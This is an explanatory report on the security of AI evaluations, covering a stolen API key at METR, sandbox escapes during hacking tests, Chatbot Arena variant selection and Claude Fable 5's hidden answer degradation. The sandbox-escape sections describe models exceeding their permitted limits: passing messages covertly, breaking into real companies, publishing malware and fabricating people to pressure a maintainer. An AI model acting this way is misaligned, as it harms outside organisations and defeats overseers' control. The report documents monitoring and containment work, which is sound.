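That comes to nearly $29,000 a day, and METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its researchers often run huge evaluations, so heavy use looked normal. Tests of unreleased models also produce many odd errors, including false warnings that METR has sent too many requests, and staff had learned to ignore them. Not every user of METR's usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding its limits. Because METR wasn't paying, it also had no bill to check or budget to exceed. The developer offered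 no way to cap spending on that type of key.

A paying customer would at least have received a bill. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid Google about $180 a month, until a thief used their key to run up some $82,000 in charges in two days. Nothing stopped the spending automatically in that case either, but a bill more than 450 times the usual size is hard to overlook.

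METR eventually realised that the extra usage was not part of any evaluation and traced it to the server. It cut off all the researcher's access, copied the server's contents for investigation, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultancy, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR concluded that the attacker had compromised only the one key.

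### May: sensitive data in the wrong database

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. They tried stolen passwords on METR's login services, scanned its newly launched services and sent phishing messages to staff.

METR had meanwhile made its own mistake, exposing a way to directly query the database behind the public website where it publishes evaluation transcripts. The queries could only read data, and by default they returned only public data, but a bug made it possible to get around that default and read unpublished results too. This should have exposed nothing more sensitive than category 2 data, but someone had accidentally put some category 3 data in the same database.

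The attackers had probed this query function in passing before METR knew about the campaign. After the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what was happening. A few days later it put the query function back online without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR took the function down again and paid a reward.

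METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read anything non-public. They would have had to find and exploit the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This argument is convincing if the logs were complete, but METR has since increased its logging of database queries, so the records from May may have had gaps. The public evidence for both incidents also comes from METR, and press reports such as ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* retell METR's post.

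### What limited the damage

In March, the limits on sensitive access worked. The researcher had no access to anything in categories 3 or 4, so the server held no key of that kind to steal. The stolen key did little harm beyond reducing METR's credit balance. If the researcher had been testing an unreleased model and had left a key to it on the server, the attacker might have had access to that model for three weeks, possibly without safeguards.

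The barriers around the server failed. METR's approved devices and lists of permitted applications could not protect the server because METR didn't manage it. The key also worked for anyone who held it, from any computer. A token that worked only through METR's proxy would have been much less useful to the thief, who would also have needed to get into the private network.

METR was luckier in May. Sensitive transcripts were in a database that strangers could query, and only a buggy default setting kept them from reading the transcripts. The barrier between categories 2 and 3 couldn't protect the data, which was already on the wrong side of it. Such barriers depend on correct labels, and the February controls on who could read which transcript did not protect a copy that someone had filed as less sensitive.

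Spot checks are a poor way to find this sort of mistake. If a database holds 10,000 transcripts and 20 of them don't belong there, someone who checks 200 at random has only about a one in three chance of finding any of the 20 (1 − 0.998<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.33). A program that compares the model's name in every transcript with a list of restricted models would catch most of the misplaced transcripts. It would also have to look for hidden chain of thought, which makes even a public model's output sensitive. METR has not listed a search like this among its changes.

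### Zero trust and METR's changes

In 2020, Rose and colleagues described an attack fairly similar to the one in March. They warned that a software agent may have to meet a lower standard of identification than a person, such as an API key instead of several forms of proof, and that an attacker who can talk to the agent might trick it or take its credentials. METR required strong logins from its people, but its researcher's agent held a plain key and gave it to a stranger who asked for it.

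Under their principles, which also cover the server, work should keep the same security when it moves to machines the organisation doesn't own, and a valid credential alone should not be enough to identify a device. Zero trust also requires watching for unusual behaviour, which is harder for an evaluator than for most organisations. If METR's normal use can jump tenfold when a test starts, a tenfold jump is weak evidence of a breach. Giving each project its own key would help. If one key normally accounted for $500 a day, an alert set at $5,000 would have gone off within hours, because the thief's use averaged $29,000 a day.

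Zero trust does not directly apply to the transcript website, which is public and needs no login. METR can't check each reader's identity or laptop. It can only make sure that the machines behind the site hold nothing secret, and it has now separated them from its internal systems.

| Weakness | Zero-trust principle | METR's change |
|---|---|---|
| A METR key on a server METR didn't manage | Trust no device without checking it | Clearer and broader rules for staff and contractors about METR credentials or data on outside machines |
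| A researcher's application with a broken login | Check identity before every access | A formal security review before a researcher puts an application online |
| Three weeks of unnoticed use | Watch for unusual behaviour and collect information | Spending alerts where possible, monitoring of unusual key use, more logging, fewer false alarms |
| Credentials that open too much for too long | Least privilege | Shorter lifetimes and narrower permissions |
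| A public website linked to internal data | Treat the internal network as hostile | A separate environment for public applications |

METR also hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, shut down old systems it no longer needed and began regular threat modelling reviews. These changes are sensible, though the spending alert is probably the weakest, because it doesn't stop spending and only works if someone reads it. A hard limit would be safer, but only the developer can build one into its API. A developer that gives away credits should want to, since it pays for the computing.

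### What secrecy costs an evaluator

Separating staff makes it harder for them to check each other's work. Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff and puts four of them on a secret test. An attacker who steals a login from one of the other 26 gets nothing from that test. But if one of the four misreads the model's transcripts, only three colleagues could notice. At METR the tasks and methods are open to more of the staff, so others can question the design of a test, but they can't check whether the transcripts support the conclusion.

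Adding a fifth person as a reviewer would be worth the risk for any result that matters. It would create one more account to protect, and Rose and colleagues point out that attackers first target the accounts with access to what they want.

People outside the evaluator can check even less. METR's staff may not make sweeping comments about developers based on private information, so the people who know most about unreleased models can say little about them. Developers also remove evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

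Security also takes time away from testing. METR's response to the tip-off in May was right, but it left staff without access to sensitive data during the investigation. A shutdown of a few days could have taken up all four days of SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although developers give it access and tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Free credits let a nonprofit run large tests without charging the companies it judges, but in March they also meant that METR got no bill that would have exposed the theft. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, so it can now afford better security. A smaller evaluator that tests the same models needs to protect the same kind of keys,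 but it may have nobody whose main job is security.

Developers therefore have good reason to ask about an evaluator's security before giving it access, but a demanding standard could exclude all but the richest evaluators. Developers could instead pay for some of the protection, or evaluators could keep fewer secrets on their own machines. Six METR staff have worked on Anthropic's hardware since October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Such arrangements leave less to steal from the evaluator, but they also expose the evaluator's work to the developer, a drawback that Bucknall and colleagues raised.

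## Cybersecurity tests in which models reached real systems

The intruders METR dealt with were people, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company during a test. Other developers then searched their records for similar cases. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

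Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of data called the flag. Developers use them to learn how much a model could help a criminal, so they usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released products. The evaluator then relies on the sandbox to confine a model that is skilled at hacking and has been instructed to attack.

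### Why the tested model counts as a possible attacker

Security engineers usually plan for attackers who want something, such as money or secrets. A model under test may break into outside systems without such a motive if it has a hard task, the skill to hack and a way out of the test environment. The threat model therefore has to be based on what the tested model can do, because its intentions are hard to establish and make little difference to a company whose database it has entered.

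Hacking tests also make such behaviour more likely than ordinary use does. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests favour models that keep trying and find ways around obstacles, and evaluators run the tests many thousands of times.

In ordinary security, the closest equivalent to a model under test is an insider, who is already past the firewall. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the evaluator Irregular, makes this comparison but points out that normal behaviour looks very different for a model. In a hacking test almost everything in the logs resembles an attack, so an alarm for suspicious activity would go off constantly. Most security tools also protect the organisation that installs them, and few protect outsiders from something inside it. These outsiders now belong in the threat model too, because they can lose data even though they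 have signed no contract and don't know that a test is running.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion on 16 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the announcement did not identify OpenAI as the source. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and connecting the two took another day.

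According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on difficult hacking tasks in OpenAI's sandboxes. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had a limited internet connection. Agents that were supposed to work alone used this service to leave each other messages. They also found previously unknown flaws in the service, got onto the internet and looked for answers to their tasks. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face's systems and separately gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

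OpenAI owned the model, the sandbox and the network, so no one disputed who was responsible. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the weak point was the package service, which the company treated as a convenience although it was a trust boundary between the agents and the internet.

OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one internal team had already seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled an outage of the package service in July did not know how significant the team's observation was.

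The choice of tasks probably contributed to the incident. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. This may be partly because an agent that has solved its task has no reason to ask for help. Even so, OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer.

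### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Within a day, the company had found three intrusions into real organisations, all connected with test environments from Irregular.

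Anthropic owned the model and told it in a prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Irregular owned the sandbox and its network. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
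- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose other systems the model then entered.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and found no others of similar severity.

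Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said that both could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the tests, and that it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. That approach is sensible, but it does not settle who should have checked the connection. The RUSI taskforce had made the developer responsible for every technical control, a difficult responsibility to meet when the evaluator runs the sandbox.

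Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. In September it took a harsher view, saying that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with clearer signs that the network was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A model's own record of its reasoning may be unreliable evidence of what it knew.

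In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is still too often for an evaluator to rely on the model to stop itself.

### Meta and Irregular's other customers

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta has not named the company. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular ran the sandbox and had left its network open to the internet.

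Two days later the office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning Meta's sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual behaviour in real time and its process for authorising tests with reduced guardrails. These are fair questions even if the configuration mistake was entirely Irregular's, because a developer can ask for proof that the sandbox is closed before it lets an evaluator run the model.

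A day before Meta's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment. In a test by Irregular in May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, ending each intrusion after identifying the company as real. Willison noted in September that Google knew about the intrusions by July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked.

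Irregular says its customers' disclosures concern one underlying issue that came from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident involved a different scenario. A shared configuration fault could explain both accounts, but Irregular doesn't give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not test anything in Irregular's post. The post also lacked dates and any way to check the promised improvements.

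Other evaluators have also searched their records. METR said in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### When the evaluator opens the internet on purpose

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different cause. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access in late July so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved.

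Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the activity began and contained the incident within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

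| Incident | Model | Sandbox | Network | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | Irregular | Irregular | Shared, with Anthropic treating the fixes as its own job |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | Irregular | Irregular | Meta blames Irregular, and a senator has questioned Meta's safeguards |
| AISI's test | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI | AISI | AISI, which chose open access; the developers let it disable the filters |

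### How often this might happen

Anthropic's first review allows a rough estimate. If each of its three incidents had been one run, the rate would be 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. An evaluator that makes 10,000 independent runs at that rate has the following chance of at least one intrusion:

1 − (1 − 1/47,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

But the three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about 1 in 23,500 and raises the chance to about 35%. The fourth incident came from transcripts outside the first review, so it can't be included in this rate.

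Both percentages assume that accidents in different runs are independent, which is doubtful here. All the intrusions came through one evaluator's environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures. Agents can also affect each other directly. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one left behind.

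Suppose that one scenario in 100 has an open internet connection and models break out of it in 1 run in 235, but they never break out of the other 99. The average across all 100 scenarios is still 1 run in 23,500. An evaluator that picks one scenario at random and runs it 10,000 times now has only about a 1% chance of any intrusion, but if it picks the faulty scenario, it should expect about 43 intrusions.

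If most accidents come from a shared fault, the evaluator could prevent nearly all of them by checking the connection once before the first run. Independent accidents would instead require it to watch every run closely.

AISI found actions outside the permitted scope in about 8% of runs, and in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. It counted any such action, even if it failed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. They do suggest that a rate measured in mostly closed environments is a poor predictor of the rate when models have internet access and a hard task.

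### The rules that followed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it announced that the tests had resumed under new rules, which apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic called the rules best practices at the time, but in September described them as requirements that partners must meet before testing.

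By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator has to verify this setup before every evaluation. That check would probably have prevented the intrusions from Irregular's environments, whatever the model believed. The limit on outside connections is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement in July, because it rules out a package service that can reach the internet.

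Before the test begins, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Passing this check doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure, since OpenAI had also tested its own. But it is sensible to use the model that is about to take the test, because a stronger model may find a flaw that an older one missed.

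The evaluator should also confirm that each task has a solution. Experience at OpenAI and AISI supports this. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat leaving the permitted scope as the only way to solve the task. In other runs, the agent broke the limits even when it had the instructions it needed, so better tasks alone won't solve the problem.

Every prompt must state which targets, actions and network connections are allowed. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation, while the instruction still makes sense. But a model can disobey an instruction. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt had named several systems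 as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

During the test, a monitor tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It needs a definition of the exercise's scope, because the model is allowed to attack only the practice network. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

These rules cover hacking tests, so the biology evaluator from the earlier example would not have to follow them. But its 100 programming tasks also run in a sandbox, and the same precautions would take little effort. Before each batch, a script inside the sandbox could try to open an ordinary website. If the page loads, the batch shouldn't start.

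OpenAI's post of 4 August on third-party cyber evaluations described a planned review but gave no finished rules. The review would examine how OpenAI identifies risky tests, agrees their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and procedures for reporting incidents. In its own evaluations, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

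In October three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least privilege, network connections only to approved destinations, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. Zero trust starts from the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network, and the practices apply that assumption to the model under test.

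An evaluator or a customer can reconstruct a test months later only if somebody has kept the right records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that each evaluation should leave a "receipt", modelled on the records companies keep when they change software. The receipt would show which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. A developer that learns of a faulty environment could then quickly find out whether its own tests had used it. The receipt would not need to contain the test questions, so the evaluator could share it without exposing them.

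### What tighter rules cost

Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests. It argues that real attackers use the internet to find tools and information, so a model that can't may look less dangerous than it is. But after the incidents it cut off access entirely until it has a new process for containing models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

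The objection holds for some tests, but it doesn't justify an open connection. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools. An evaluator can allow this through a short list of approved sites or by keeping copies inside the sandbox, and AISI is building finer network controls for this purpose. A closed test will still lose some realism, since it can't show how well a model deceives real strangers. But an evaluator shouldn't measure that on people who haven't agreed to take part. It could use volunteers or paid staff, though they would know they were in some kind of test.

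The worry about control has more substance. An evaluator is supposed to check the developer, but here the developer sets the conditions of the check. If an evaluator wants internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with it to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. A developer with that much say could refuse a test because the result might be embarrassing, and call the refusal a security decision. It can also pause all outside testing, as Anthropic did.

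Most of the rules give the developer little new power. The evaluator still runs its own sandbox and monitor, and the published rules don't require it to hand over its questions or logs. Decisions about exceptions are the difficult part, and they would be easier to trust if the developer had to give written reasons that the evaluator could publish, or if both followed a standard written by someone else. The agencies' practices could be a starting point, but they are voluntary.

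Time may be a bigger problem than control. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, and Anthropic wants partners to do lengthy escape testing before a large evaluation. One day of escape testing would take up a third to a half of that time, so developers that want safer tests need to give evaluators longer. If a test was run without internet access, the evaluator should state this next to the score, because an attacker who obtains the same model will have internet access.

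## Chatbot Arena and the problem of knowing which model was tested

A safe sandbox and a careful test are of little use if the tested model is not the one people will use. An evaluator who works through an API knows the model only by its name, and the developer can connect that name to any model. In April 2025 Meta submitted a special version of a model to a public ranking. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model designed to give weaker answers to certain requests without telling the user.

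### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

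When Meta released Llama 4, an experimental version of its Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version was optimised for conversation and was not publicly available. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported, though score differences between models were often marginal.

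Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta replied that it often explores several variants, according to AI News. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder quotes him as saying that results "were fudged a little bit".

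Arena checked the claim by adding the standard model to its site, which it could do because Meta had published the weights. For a closed model, the only available comparison is the public API, which the developer also controls.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million Arena votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10. Arena published scores only for models that their developers released, so a developer could drop the others without their scores becoming public. Willison complained that Arena's first reply to the paper skipped over this point.

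Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so we can only infer that Meta published its best one. The inference seems reasonable, because a company would have little reason to test 27 variants and ignore the results.

Picking the best score is a problem even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score β̂ is the model's true strength plus some luck in the votes, and the highest of N scores tends to be one that had good luck:

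E[max(β̂<sub>1</sub>, …, β̂<sub>N</sub>)] > E[β̂<sub>k</sub>], for N of at least 2.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer with 27 attempts can exploit that noise.

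How much the developer gains is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues report the gain in their simulation as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

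The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. As a rough estimate, the best of 27 equally good models would then score about two standard errors, or 21 points, above its true strength. That is about five places in the part of the ranking where the copies landed. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between second and 32nd place, and the experimental Maverick probably pleased Arena's voters more than the standard one.

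New votes after release remove the luck from a model's score, but they don't help if the developer has released a different model from the one tested. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers both problems. Developers may still test several private variants, but if a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test it again. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference.

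### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its system card, a 319-page document describing the model's safety testing, included a paragraph about requests for help with developing frontier language models. If a classifier (a smaller program that screens requests) flagged such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would not be notified. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the possible methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and a small amount of extra training.

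Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Arena study, complained that evaluators could no longer tell whether Fable 5 couldn't do a task or a filter had blocked it. The system card disclosed the policy, but nothing in a weak reply indicated that the policy had caused it.

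The company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, gave a practical reason for the secrecy in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. This is a sensible argument about attackers, but by following it the company treats every evaluator as an attacker.

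Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now visibly route flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. Fortune (2026) reported that the API would return a reason when a request was refused.

Evaluators could then see the blocking, but they still had to decide how to count it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused.

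Some evaluators also had to look for the switch, which in Claude Code appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

### What the answers alone can show

An evaluator with only API access can still record every refusal code, search the logs for a change of model, and repeat its questions after the release to compare the scores. It should do this through an ordinary customer's account, since a developer that recognises the evaluator's account could treat it differently.

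Suppose the unreleased model gets 80% of questions right and the evaluator wants to notice if the public version gets only 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of questions for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,090.

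The evaluator with 1,000 biology questions is slightly short of this and would detect the drop about 76% of the time. Detecting a drop from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 questions per model.

The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. If both models get the same questions, the evaluator can compare their answers one by one, which usually takes fewer questions. For example, if 10% of the answers change from right to wrong in the public version and 5% change from wrong to right, about 470 questions are enough to detect the difference. But the second run exposes the questions to the developer again.

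A significant drop in the score is good evidence that something has changed, although it could be a filter or setting rather than the model. A matching score is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because two different models can both get 80%. A developer could replace a model with a cheaper one that does equally well on biology and worse on everything else. Comparing the full text of the replies would catch more substitutions, but models usually vary their wording from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator would still be comparing averages.

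Rare interventions are even harder to detect. If a filter affects 0.03% of ordinary requests, a random sample of 1,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. The evaluator would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance. It could instead write questions meant to trigger the filter. But if the filter is hidden, the evaluator would need to know what the unfiltered model would have answered to tell whether a poor answer came from the filter or the model.

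### A signed result from an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a secure enclave, so that neither side has to show its secrets to the other. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. A new enclave starts from published software and produces an attestation, the signed report of what it is running. Both sides check it.
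3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the program and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. The developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator never sees the weights.
5. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, program and questions, and adds it to a public log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
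6. After release, another enclave loads the model for customers and refuses to continue if its hash differs from the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signature linking it to the model, the customer's prompt and the test result.

For closed models, this could replace Arena's written promise with something a customer's software could check. It also protects the evaluator's questions better than a promise of "zero data retention".

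Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The enclave couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. It also had little memory, so they compressed the model to 4-bit numbers. The figures below apply their measured prices and speeds to a test of 1,000 questions that uses 500,000 tokens. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

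| Set-up | Cost | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors, compressed model | $29 | 75 hours | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $13 | 68 hours | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.60 | 41 minutes | 58.9% |

The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors outside an enclave. According to the paper's price table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

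An evaluator can afford $29. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because the signature would be valid for a score about seven points below the full model's. The prototype can sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another, but this doesn't make their scores equal. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the extra cost to about five times and to run the small model uncompressed. At the time of the paper, such enclaves could not combine several GPUs, so a model too large for one GPU wouldn't fit.

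Both sides must also trust the hardware's maker, which for the prototype was Amazon. Running the test on several makers' enclaves would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the weights and the questions. Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws, including BadRAM, published in 2025. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The risk is greatest if the developer keeps the machine in its own building, because the developer has a reason to want a better score and would then also have physical access.

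### A proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied the idea to AI tests in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024). A zk-SNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In outline, it works like this for a test:

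1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. It can't change the weights later without changing the hash.
2. Software turns the model's calculation into a very long list of equations. Only someone who has carried out the calculation correctly can satisfy them all.
3. The developer runs the model on each question and produces a proof that the hashed weights gave that answer.
4. The developer combines the proofs into one claim, such as 800 right answers out of 1,000.
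5. Anyone can check the claim against the hash and the questions without seeing the weights.

A customer could later ask for the same kind of proof for an ordinary reply. No one has to trust Amazon or a chip maker, because the proof's security comes from mathematics.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower. Even if it were only 100 times slower than their enclave, the test that took 75 hours there would take more than ten months.

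It also protects only the developer's secrets, because the developer has to run the model and produce the proofs, and so sees every question. That is fine for a public benchmark, but the evaluator with 1,000 unpublished questions would have to reveal them to get the proof. For private tests, an enclave is the better choice despite the hardware risk.

### From the tested model to the customer's answer

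Both methods can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular score. But customers use a whole system, which may add standing instructions to the prompt, screen the request, send it to a different model or block the reply.

Fable 5, for example, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners and with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A hash of that model would be the same for both products. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But Fable 5's score on the science questions changed by almost 38 points depending on how refusals were treated.

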